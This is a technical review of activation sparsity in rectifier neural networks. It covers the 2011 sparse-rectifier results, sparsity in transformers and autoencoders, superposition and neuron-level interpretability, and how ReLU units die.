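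The most direct test of the zeros' effect used a rescaled softplus, (1/α) log(1 + e^(αz)), which is ordinary softplus at α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. The middle columns of the table below give the function's value and slope at z = −1, where a ReLU outputs zero, and the last column gives the test error on NORB.

| α | Output at z = −1 | Slope at z = −1 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 17.68% |
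| 1.3 | 0.185 | 0.214 | 17.53% |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.119 | 16.9% |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 16.66% |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 16.54% |
| ∞ (ReLU) | 0 | 0 | 16.40% |

The error falls at every step down the table, whereas it should rise if blocked gradients hurt learning. This is good evidence that a sharp corner at zero does no harm on this task, but weaker evidence that exact zeros help. At α = 6, where no output is exactly zero, the error had already fallen by 1.14 of the total 1.28 points. The remaining 0.14 points are within the sampling error for 58,320 test images, so values very close to zero seem to have been enough to produce the improvement.

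The hypothesis also concerns the whole network on a given input, and explains how the gradient gets past the units that are off. A unit that is off on every input is a different problem, because the gradient that flows through other units does not update that unit's weights.

### Why rectifiers failed as output units

The zeros did cause trouble in one place, the output layer of the autoencoder used in pre-training. That layer has to reproduce the input, and a rectified unit there can get stuck at 0. If the target is 0.7 and the unit's pre-activation is −0.2, the output is 0 and the squared error is 0.49, but the slope is also 0, so the error doesn't change the unit's weights. A softplus unit with the same pre-activation outputs 0.598 with a slope of 0.45, so its weights move in the right direction.

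Glorot and colleagues suggested that hidden units don't have the same problem because the gradient can still flow through other, active units. But only one output unit predicts each target, so if that unit is wrongly off, no other unit can supply the missing value.

"Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" compares softplus, sigmoid, linear and rectified output layers, keeping the hidden layers rectified in each case. Softplus outputs with a squared error generalized best on images. On text, sigmoid outputs worked best, with the hidden activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

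### How sparse the trained networks were

After training, an average of 83.4% of the hidden units' outputs were exactly zero on MNIST, 73.8% on NORB, 72.0% on CIFAR10 and 68.0% on NISTP. In a layer of 1,000 units, an average of 166 were therefore on for an MNIST image, 280 for a CIFAR10 image and 320 for an NISTP character. Glorot and colleagues note that these figures are still well below the 95 to 99% sparsity hypothesized for the brain.

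As with layers A and B earlier, these averages don't show which units were off. On MNIST, every unit might have fired on 16.6% of the images, or 400 of the 1,000 units might have been dead while the other 600 each fired on about 28%. The advantages claimed for sparse codes apply only to units that are on for some inputs and off for others. Nair and Hinton had published activation frequencies, but Glorot and colleagues give neither these nor a count of dead units.

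The text experiments show that training doesn't always increase the number of zeros in a network. The networks learned to predict the star ratings, from 1 to 5, of OpenTable restaurant reviews, using 10,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled reviews. Each review became a list of 5,000 zeros and ones marking which common words it contained, and on average 30 of the entries (0.6%) were ones. The hidden layers had 5,000 units each. The error measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), in stars.

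| Network | RMSE | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 0.885 | 99.4% (the input itself) |
| Rectifier, 1 layer | 0.807 | 28.9% |
| Rectifier, 3 layers | 0.746 | 53.9% |
| Tanh, 3 layers | 0.774 | 0.0% |

The one-layer network had only 28.9% zeros, far fewer than the 50% expected at initialization, even though its training included an L1 penalty. Training can therefore reduce sparsity below its initial level as well as increase it.

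Glorot and colleagues suggest that rectifiers suited this task because the input is very sparse and varies in its number of non-zero entries. The three-layer rectifier network beat the tanh network by 0.028 stars, with standard errors or deviations below 0.01. But the two functions differ in more than their zeros, and the extra layers made a bigger difference than the choice of function. Pre-training also mattered, since without it the three-layer rectifier network could not get its error below 0.833. On a standard set of Amazon product reviews, the same kind of network told positive reviews from negative ones with 78.95% accuracy, against 73.72% for the best earlier model.

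### The penalty behind the figures

Glorot and colleagues write that rectifier units "naturally lead to sparse networks", but they also report using an L1 penalty on the activations. In the image experiments, they applied it with a coefficient of 0.001 during both pre-training and the final training. They used it to prevent very large activations, which are possible because rectifiers have no maximum, and to increase sparsity. The text experiments also used an L1 penalty, but the paper doesn't give its coefficient. The 50% sparsity at initialization is the only sparsity figure that certainly doesn't depend on a penalty.

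Later papers, such as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), still cite the 2011 paper for the sparsity that arises in ReLU networks. That explanation leaves out part of why the trained networks were sparse.

It is hard to tell from the coefficient how much the penalty contributed to the sparsity. Even a small coefficient can produce a large penalty, because it multiplies a sum over all the units. If the 500 or so active units in an MNIST network had an average value of 1, the penalty would add 0.5 to the loss, while guessing evenly among the ten digits gives a loss of about 2.3. But a network can also reduce the penalty without turning any units off. Halving a layer's weights and biases and doubling the weights that lead out of it halves the L1 norm of that layer's activations, without changing the network's function or its zeros. Because of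 this freedom to rescale, which Glorot and colleagues mention as a drawback of rectifiers in general, a given coefficient could have had a strong or a weak effect on the zeros.

On each input where a unit is on, the penalty pushes the activation down by a constant amount, however small the activation already is. It does nothing on inputs where the unit is off, so it can turn units off but never directly turn one back on.

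A separate sweep on MNIST comes closest to a controlled test. Glorot and colleagues trained 200 randomly initialized networks without pre-training, using L1 coefficients from 0 to 0.01, and plotted test error against final sparsity. Networks with 70% to almost 85% zeros had similar errors, and the error rose above that range. The main MNIST result, with 83.4% zeros, is near the upper end of the range.

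The sweep shows that a rectifier network can tolerate a large share of zeros on an easy task. It doesn't show that zeros improve accuracy, because the error was flat rather than falling. The flat stretch would look the same if the penalty had killed units the network didn't need, and a network with 3,000 hidden units may well have more than it needs for MNIST.

The paper also doesn't say how sparse the networks trained with no penalty were, although the sweep apparently included them, since its range of coefficients starts at 0. If they were the ones at around 70% sparsity, training alone had added about 20 percentage points to the initial 50%. If they were nearer 50%, the penalty caused nearly all of the increase.

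Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, ran a similar sweep and did report the unpenalized case. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average of 911 of the 5,632 hidden units in a layer were on for each token without a penalty (about 84% zeros). With the penalty they recommend, the average fell below 30. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, saw the zeros in a small language model rise from about 50% to 82% during training with no sparsity objective. Both results make it more plausible that the networks of 2011 would have become fairly sparse without a penalty, but they come from much larger models of a different design, and the one-layer review network became less sparse even with a penalty.

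## How much sparsity appears when nothing asks for it

Even without a sparsity term in the loss, training raises the share of zero activations in most ReLU classifiers and language models well above the initial 50%. In a ReLU autoencoder, it can instead lower that share almost to 0%. The outcome depends on whether the gradient of the task loss lowers or raises the units' pre-activations.

### Image classifiers

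Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, measured how often ReLU units are on in four convolutional networks for CIFAR10, an image dataset that Glorot and colleagues had also used. Two of the networks, VGG-9 and VGG-16, are plain stacks of layers, and the other two are residual networks, or ResNets, in which skip connections add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The training loss included weight decay, which shrinks the weights, but no penalty on the activations. Douglas and Yu recorded the share of positive pre-activations in each layer throughout training and averaged it over ten runs.

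In every layer of VGG-9, the share fell during training and ended below 0.5, with lower values towards the output. The ResNets showed the same trend with depth among layers of the same type, with or without a skip connection. In VGG-16, however, the lowest share, about 0.204, was in layer 8, near the middle.

Units in layers with a skip connection were active more often. This is expected, because a skip connection usually adds the output of an earlier ReLU, which is never negative and so cannot lower the pre-activation.

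The networks also used batch normalization, whose last step adds a learned shift to each unit's centred pre-activations. The shift normally starts at zero, so about half of the pre-activations are positive at first. If the pre-activations are roughly normally distributed, a positive share of 0.204 means that training moved the shift to about 0.83 standard deviations below zero.

Douglas and Yu take the low shares in VGG-9 as a sign that sparse outputs are desirable for classification. That doesn't follow, because they had no denser networks of the same design to compare with VGG-9. The shares are also averages over whole layers, so they include any units that had died.

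### Transformers

The fall is much larger in transformers. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each transformer layer, which has a single hidden layer and processes each token separately. T5-Base, a language model, has 24 of these MLPs with 3,072 ReLU units each. At the start of training, about 50% of the units were on for a typical token. By the end, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 units per MLP, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

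A small group of always-on units could have produced the same average, like the two in layer B earlier. Li and colleagues checked for this on 409,600 tokens in the first layer of a trained T5. A few units fired on about half of the tokens, around 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%, and none was dead. The other layers looked similar.

Vision transformers also became sparse. They normally use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Replacing it with ReLU reduced accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%, and about 6% of the trained network's units were on. In T5, wider MLPs had a smaller percentage of their units on, but more units on in total.

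Li and colleagues also measured how much sparsity an L1 penalty adds, which the 2011 paper does not show. They trained a ViT on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs.

| L1 coefficient | Units on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67% | 74.85% |
| 0.001 | 5.39% | 75.03% |
| 0.01 | 4.52% | 74.98% |
| 0.1 | 3.34% | 74.55% |
| 1.0 | 1.60% | 73.21% |

Training without a penalty lowered the share of active units from about 50% to about 6%. The strongest penalty lowered it by another 4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

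One possible cause of this sparsity is that real data have a simple structure, which a few units per input can capture. Li and colleagues tested this with ViTs on a larger image collection by removing the structure. When they replaced every label with a random one, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its units on. The result was the same when they kept the labels but replaced the photographs with random pixels.

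Sparsity also appeared when the network did not have enough capacity to memorise its training set. Li and colleagues generated new random images with random labels throughout training, so the network never saw the same example twice. The middle layers became denser, but only about 10 to 20% of their units were on, still far below 50%. Labels, images and spare capacity all affect the amount of sparsity, but none of them is necessary for it.

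In this last experiment there was nothing to learn. The network could do no better than give every class the same probability, and anything the hidden units added was noise. Li and colleagues ran a smaller version with ten classes and networks with one hidden layer. Accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of chance, and the share of active units fell nearly to zero.

### Why the first training steps lower the activations

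Li and colleagues proved that training starts by reducing this kind of noise, whatever the data. Let unit i have pre-activation pᵢ and a vector of outgoing weights vᵢ, so that the network's output is

f = ReLU(p₁)v₁ + ReLU(p₂)v₂ + …

Let the loss be the squared error L = ½‖f − y‖², where y is the target. For a unit k that is on, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂pₖ = (f − y) · vₖ

Unit k itself contributes pₖvₖ to f. Separating that contribution from the rest gives

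∂L/∂pₖ = pₖ‖vₖ‖² + (output of the other units − y) · vₖ

Before training, the outgoing weights are random with mean zero and unrelated to one another and to the target. The second term therefore averages to zero over the random weights. The first term is positive whenever the unit is on, so the average gradient is positive. Because training moves against the gradient, it lowers pₖ on average.

For example, suppose that pₖ is 0.5, ‖vₖ‖² is 1 and the second term is 2. The gradient is 2.5, so the activation falls. The usual symmetric initialization is equally likely to give vₖ the opposite sign, which makes the second term −2 and the gradient −1.5, so the activation rises. The two gradients average 0.5, so the net push is downward.

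The result also holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Suppose an untrained network has two classes and a single unit is on, with an activation of 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. The network then gives the first class a probability of 88%. The gradient on the pre-activation is −0.24 if the first class is correct and 1.76 if the second is. If the two classes are equally likely, the average gradient is positive, so gradient descent lowers the activation on average.

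The average push, pₖ‖vₖ‖², weakens as the activation approaches zero, whereas the push of an L1 penalty stays constant, so it may lower an activation without making it zero. But a unit has the same weights and bias for every input, so a step that lowers its activation on one input can turn it off on another. For example, if its pre-activation is 3 on one input and 0.1 on another, a step that lowers the bias by 0.2, mainly because of the first input, also turns the unit off for the second. The second input then provides no gradient to turn the unit back on. In a unit without a bias, a change to the weights can have the same effect on inputs that resemble each other.

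Measurements in BERT, an older language model, fit this account. Li and colleagues trained a version with ReLU units and found that the average pre-activation started at zero but soon became negative. The distribution was similar with GELU and sigmoid units, whose outputs also approach zero when the pre-activation is very negative. The distribution was different with tanh units, and that network did not become sparse.

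The proof covers only the start of training, because the outgoing weights soon depend on the targets. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) criticises earlier theories for covering only shallow networks, short training or special training methods. It instead links sparsity to flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. If a unit's pre-activation is well below zero, small changes to its incoming weights leave its output at zero, so keeping many units off makes a solution flatter. Both explanations could be right, since the first concerns the start of training and the second concerns the solution that training reaches.

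### Autoencoders with and without a regularizer

An autoencoder's hidden units have to carry enough information to rebuild the input, so minimizing the reconstruction error can discourage zero activations. Whether it does depends on the width of the hidden layer and any other terms in the loss.

Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) assume in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* that each input entry averages zero over the data. The weighted sum of the inputs then also averages zero, so a unit's average pre-activation equals its bias. A unit without a bias can be sparse only if a few large positive pre-activations balance many small negative ones.

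The loss in their analysis is the reconstruction error J plus λR, where R is a regularizer, an extra term that discourages some unwanted property of the network. Each training step changes the bias b by

Δb = −η(∂J/∂b + λ ∂R/∂b)

where η is the learning rate. The reconstruction error can push the bias in either direction. Under some further assumptions about the data and the errors, its gradient is at most 2σ√n‖w‖ in size, where n is the number of input entries, σ is the typical error in each of them and w is the unit's weight vector. If the regularizer's gradient is positive and larger than this bound, the average pre-activation has to fall. For n = 100, ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 2. Once training has reduced σ to 0.01, the bound is only 0.2, so a fairly weak regularizer is enough.

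Some regularizers lower the bias as a side effect. A contractive autoencoder penalizes its hidden units for being sensitive to small changes in the input. With softplus units, this penalty lowers the bias because the slope of softplus is smaller at lower pre-activations. With ReLU units it doesn't, because the slope is 1 at every positive pre-activation and a slightly lower bias doesn't change it. Arpit and colleagues confirmed this in networks with 1,000 hidden ReLU units, trained on MNIST and on patches of CIFAR10 images. When they fixed the length of the weight vectors, strengthening the penalty didn't change the average activation frequency.

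In denoising autoencoders, adding more noise to the inputs made ReLU units fire less often. This was surprising because the regularizer has no effect on a ReLU unit's bias in the theoretical approximation, which averages over all possible noise. Arpit and colleagues traced the effect to a term that cancels out in that average but not over the limited number of noisy copies used in training. When they trained networks with only that term added to the loss, units again fired less often as the noise increased. Glorot and colleagues had pre-trained their networks as denoising autoencoders, so the noise may have contributed to the 2011 sparsity figures alongside the L1 penalty.

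Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, found dense rather than sparse activations in ReLU autoencoders trained without an activation penalty. The networks had far fewer hidden units than input dimensions, for example 5 units for 1,000 dimensions. A network of that size can at best match principal component analysis (PCA), which reconstructs the input linearly from the five directions in which the data vary most. The ReLU autoencoder came close to PCA only if the encoder and decoder had separate weights and the biases were trained. The biases then became large and positive, which kept the units on for nearly every input and made the network almost linear.

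With zero bias, a ReLU unit transmits only the positive half of a direction. If a coordinate u runs from −3 to 3, the output max(0, u) is 0 for every negative u, so −1 and −3 give the same output. With a bias of 3, the output is u + 3, which keeps all the information, but the unit is practically always on. The added 3 also leaves an unwanted constant in the reconstruction, which explains the small error that remained in Refinetti and Goldt's network. When they did not train the biases, the error was roughly that of PCA with half as many directions.

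The two results are compatible because the theorem of Arpit and colleagues requires a regularizer that outweighs the reconstruction error. Refinetti and Goldt used no regularizer on the biases, so nothing opposed the reconstruction error when it pushed them up.

Sparsity also depends on the network's width. A network with enough units can use two of them to represent one direction, since u = max(0, u) − max(0, −u), and each can then be off half of the time without losing information. Arpit and colleagues used 1,000 hidden units for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, which is enough to do this for some directions. A network with 5 units and 5 important directions has no extra units to do this with.

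The narrow autoencoder also shows that the first training steps do not determine how sparse a network ends up. Li and colleagues' proof applies to any target unrelated to the random outgoing weights, including the input of an autoencoder with separate decoder weights. The autoencoder's activations should therefore also fall on average at first, yet its biases end up large and positive.

Fawzi, Davies and Frossard (2014) noted in *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* that a rectifier network may not be sparse if its biases can take any value. They suggested that this could be why Glorot and colleagues added an L1 penalty. Their own classifier gives all hidden units the same fixed negative bias.

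### Current language models

Most current language models use GELU or SiLU, neither of which gives exact zeros over a range of inputs. SiLU multiplies the pre-activation z by its sigmoid, which gives about −0.14 at z = −3. Many models also have gated hidden layers, which compute two weighted sums for each hidden unit. They apply the activation function to one sum, the gate, and multiply the result by the other. A layer with a SiLU gate is called SwiGLU. If the gate uses ReLU instead, the unit's output is zero whenever the gate's weighted sum is zero or negative.

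*Stochastic activations* (2025) compares ReLU and SiLU in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After training, 94.8% of the gate outputs were zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. Squared ReLU, max(0, z)², is zero for the same inputs as ReLU. Zhu and colleagues found 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU and has 8 billion parameters. The share hardly varied with the text, and the lowest average in any of 256 test batches was 91.8%. The exact level is hard to predict, however. The unpenalized model of Cetin and colleagues, also a gated ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters, had only about 84% zeros.

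Developers can also put ReLU into a model that started with another activation function. In *Stochastic activations*, fine-tuning a SiLU model with ReLU produced 79.9% zeros, but the model no longer performed competitively. Switching at random between SiLU and ReLU for most of training and using only ReLU at the end gave 85 to 88% zeros and competitive performance.

These percentages describe only the hidden units of the MLPs. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports the share of zeros in the inputs to weight matrices throughout a model converted to ReLU. The inputs to the weights that lead out of the MLP's hidden layer were 87.6% zeros, but the inputs to most of the other weight matrices were between 1% and 3% zeros. Over the whole model, the zeros made only about 24% of the multiplications unnecessary.

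A mild L1 penalty makes ReLU models much sparser. With the coefficient that Cetin and colleagues recommend, an average of 39 units per layer were active in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 24 in one with 2 billion. Average accuracy on seven tasks stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that of models without the penalty. The number of active units varied between tokens, and a layer's maximum was often more than ten times its average. Pieces of common web addresses, which are easy to continue, activated the fewest units, and informative words such as "formaldehyde" activated the most. Glorot and colleagues had predicted that the number of active units would vary with how much information the input contains.

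For models without exact zeros, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* defines sparsity as the share of values that can be removed. The method keeps the values with the largest magnitudes in a layer until those magnitudes add up to a chosen fraction p of the layer's total, and sets the rest to zero. With the values 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and p = 0.8, it keeps the 5 and the 3, so the sparsity is 60%. The "critical sparsity" is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

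| Model | Hidden units | Gate | MLP input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 37.3% |

Critical sparsity measures the share of activations that can be removed without much loss in performance, and it varies with the task. It has little to do with the activation function, because about as much can be removed from the MLP's input, which has not passed through the gate's activation function, as from the gate. Removing the zeros in a ReLU model changes nothing, so its critical sparsity is at least its share of exact zeros. The ReLU models with more than 90% zeros therefore have higher critical sparsity than any model in the table, although they also differ in design and training.

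### When the 2011 claim holds

Rectifiers lead to sparse networks without a penalty when the hidden layers are wide, the task is to classify inputs or predict tokens, and training can make the pre-activations negative. Skip connections that add positive values weaken the effect, and narrow layers probably do too. In MLP-Mixer, an image classifier, Li and colleagues found that more than 50% of the units were active in the layers that combine information from different parts of the image. They suggest that these layers, with 384 units, are too small to be sparse. Without a penalty, rectifiers also don't lead to sparsity in an autoencoder that has to pass both positive and negative values through a few units.

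The image networks of 2011 were wide classifiers, so more than 50% of their hidden activations would probably have been zero even without the penalty. Li and colleagues ran the closest test, training networks with one hidden layer on MNIST with no sparsity term. As they increased the layer's width from 32 to 131,072 units, the share of active units fell. The one-layer review network, with only 28.9% zeros, is harder to explain. Its hidden layer was no wider than its input, and pre-training it as an autoencoder may have raised the biases, as in Refinetti and Goldt's networks.

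## Whether exact zeros separate the factors in the data

Disentangling was the best known of the benefits claimed for zeros in 2011. The claim combines two ideas. One is stability, which means a small change to the input leaves the set of active units mostly the same. The other is that each unit tracks a single cause of variation, or factor. Glorot and colleagues argued explicitly only for stability, and their experiments tested neither idea.

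### Stability without separation

Suppose the data vary in two factors, u and v, which can each be positive or negative. Layers C and D each have four ReLU units without biases. The pre-activations in layer C are u, −u, v and −v, and those in layer D are u + v, u − v, v − u and −u − v.

| Input | Activations in layer C | Activations in layer D |
|---|---|---|
| u = 3, v = 1 | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0, 0 |
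| u = 3, v = 1.5 | 3, 0, 1.5, 0 | 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0 |

Both layers have two units on for almost every input, and raising v from 1 to 1.5 leaves the same units on in each. In layer C, only the unit for v changes its value, while in layer D both active units change. Layer D is as sparse as layer C, and its set of active units is as stable in this test, but none of its units tracks a single factor. Layer D still keeps all the information about u and v, since adding its first two activations and subtracting the last two gives 2u, and a similar sum gives 2v.

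A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this can happen even if there are enough units for all the features, just because independent features don't align with the units, as in layer D.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that ReLU may encourage features to align with units because it acts on each unit separately, but that it doesn't guarantee this alignment. In a purely linear layer, one could rotate the outputs and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the function the network computes. With ReLU, most rotations would change the function.

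### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a reason why features might not line up with units. A network may benefit from representing more features than it has dimensions. If the features are rarely present, it can store them as overlapping directions. This arrangement, called superposition, occasionally confuses one feature with another.

The smallest example has two features in one dimension. The features x₁ and x₂ are usually zero and never negative, and the network stores only h = x₁ − x₂. It reads x₁ back as max(0, h) and x₂ as max(0, −h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, the readings are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3, so the readings are 0.3 and 0, and x₂ is lost. But if each feature is independently present on 5% of inputs, both are present on only 0.25%. Shi and colleagues explain that as the features become rarer, the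 ReLU readings become almost perfect, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to do this with synthetic features. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features x into a shorter vector and then tried to recover them:

h = Wx

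x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored only the two most important features, much as PCA would. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them. In a larger version with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the extra features first appeared in opposite pairs, like x₁ and x₂ above, and then in more complicated arrangements. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than 5 features, however sparse they were.

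### How a negative bias removes interference

When directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up part of the others, an effect known as interference. Suppose five features have directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart around a circle, and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Each feature's reading starts as the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature 1's.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
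|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU alone removes the negative interference. The negative bias also removes the weak positive interference, so features 2 and 5 no longer seem to be present.

However, the reading for feature 1 is now 0.69 instead of 1. The network can bring it back to about 1 by making the directions about 1.2 times as long and lowering the bias to −0.45. But a feature with a value of 0.5 then gives a reading of only 0.27, and one with a value of 0.3 gives a reading of 0.

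Strong interference still passes through the ReLU. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, their directions sum to a vector pointing exactly along feature 2. With the original lengths and a bias of −0.31, the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two features that are present. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

### Sparse layers with polysemantic units

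In these toy networks the compressed vector h has no activation function, and the network applies ReLU only when it reconstructs the features. But features can also share units in a hidden layer of ReLUs. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units represents 10,000 features, each present on 0.1% of inputs, and each feature turns on five units chosen at random. Each unit then responds to 50 features on average.

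A typical input contains 10 features and turns on about 49 units, so the layer is about 95% sparse and each unit fires on about 5% of inputs. Every unit mixes dozens of unrelated features, even though the layer looks highly selective by activation sparsity and activation frequency. Fewer than one input in 300 accidentally turns on all five units of an absent feature, so the combination of active units nearly always identifies the features present.

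Researchers give this reason for training a sparse autoencoder on activations that may already be sparse. Each zero in the layer belongs to a unit, which can be off only when all 50 of its features are absent. A dictionary with at least 10,000 latents could give each feature its own latent, so a typical input would have an L0 of 10 instead of 49. The encoder's biases could filter out interference, as in the five-feature example.

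Features share units arbitrarily in the 1,000-unit example, but the sharing may be less random in real networks. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a method that breaks the hidden activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into sparse combinations of neurons (hidden units) that fire together. These combinations were better than SAE latents at steering the models' output, and the same combinations recurred across features with related meanings.

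### The case for reading single neurons

Early attempts to interpret single neurons in language models went badly. In 2023, an OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who founded that project and now works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable and that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition.

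Hidden units in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, are gated, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata calls each sign of a unit's activation a neuron pole. In Cammarata's preliminary audits of the model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

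Neurons look simpler when we count poles instead of whole neurons. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two jobs, but each of its poles has one. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons could still have two unrelated jobs. Counting poles is still reasonable because a neuron with activation h is equivalent to two rectified units, max(0, h) and max(0, −h), with opposite outgoing weights. A ReLU network would need a separate unit for each pole.

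Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1, an image classifier, across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, whereas superposition implies that smaller networks should pack unrelated features together.

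In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the model's internal state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

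The John neuron contributes the name through its negative activations, which add −w. Because an activation has only one sign at a time, a neuron that contributes one concept through w and an unrelated one through −w never contributes both at once, so it wouldn't raise the 1% figure. That figure is also a share of sampled cases, while Cammarata's is a share of poles, so the two aren't directly comparable.

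These results don't support the idea that exact zeros separate factors. The language models use SiLU gates, which almost never output exactly zero, so if their neurons are clean, clean neurons don't require exact zeros. InceptionV1 does use ReLU, but Cammarata and colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In Cammarata's retrained version, improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

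### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a single function. According to a Newsroom America article (2026) about the essay, Cammarata now thinks that a famous InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share. If a V shape is a feature, the neuron has one function, but it still doesn't separate cats from cars. Similarly, the John neuron has one output, but its activation doesn't reveal whether a text is about software or scripture. The 2011 claim was about separating the causes of variation in the input, and a neuron with a consistent output can still fail to separate them.

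The share of poles with one job also depends on how many weak activations the count includes, and Cammarata says it should be taken only as a rough guide. In Qwen3-32B, a "Titanic" neuron activates strongly for the ship and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. In small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its groups of neurons, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single kind of function, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Written descriptions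 of the neurons predicted whether they would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

The weak activations could still carry other features. Anthropic encountered this possibility with SoLU, an activation function designed to discourage superposition. SoLU made neurons easier to interpret but initially reduced performance. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that adding a normalization step restored performance, but the researchers then suspected that part of the gain came from superposition returning through small activations.

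The 92.2% figure also looks less impressive when compared with results from other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear meaning, explaining the largest model's full response to a single token would involve hundreds of thousands of them.

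Particular behaviours may involve far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task, and that neurons described the model's computation as sparsely as SAEs did. These results weaken the case for always training a dictionary first, but they don't show that each neuron represents only one feature.

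Tests on ordinary text also do not rule out rare second functions. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the data used, and a neuron can appear to have one function because the sample contains no input that triggers another. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons can therefore be useful detectors without being the best available measure of a factor. The 90% figure still needs an independent test, and inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to provide one.

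## How a rectified unit dies, and what prevents it

Training can make a ReLU unit's pre-activation negative for every input, so the unit always outputs zero, and it then usually stays that way. How much this matters depends on whether the network needed the unit.

### What counts as dead

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays inactive. A convolutional filter counts as dead only if it outputs zero at every position in every image.

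Checking a whole training set is slow, so they used 512 training examples, or 2,048 for ImageNet. A sample can't fully separate dead units from units that rarely fire. A unit that fires on 1% of inputs has a 28% chance of staying off for a whole batch of 128 and a 0.6% chance of staying off for 512 examples. A unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs has a 60% chance of staying off for all 512. A unit that is off for one batch can still learn from the next batch that turns it on.

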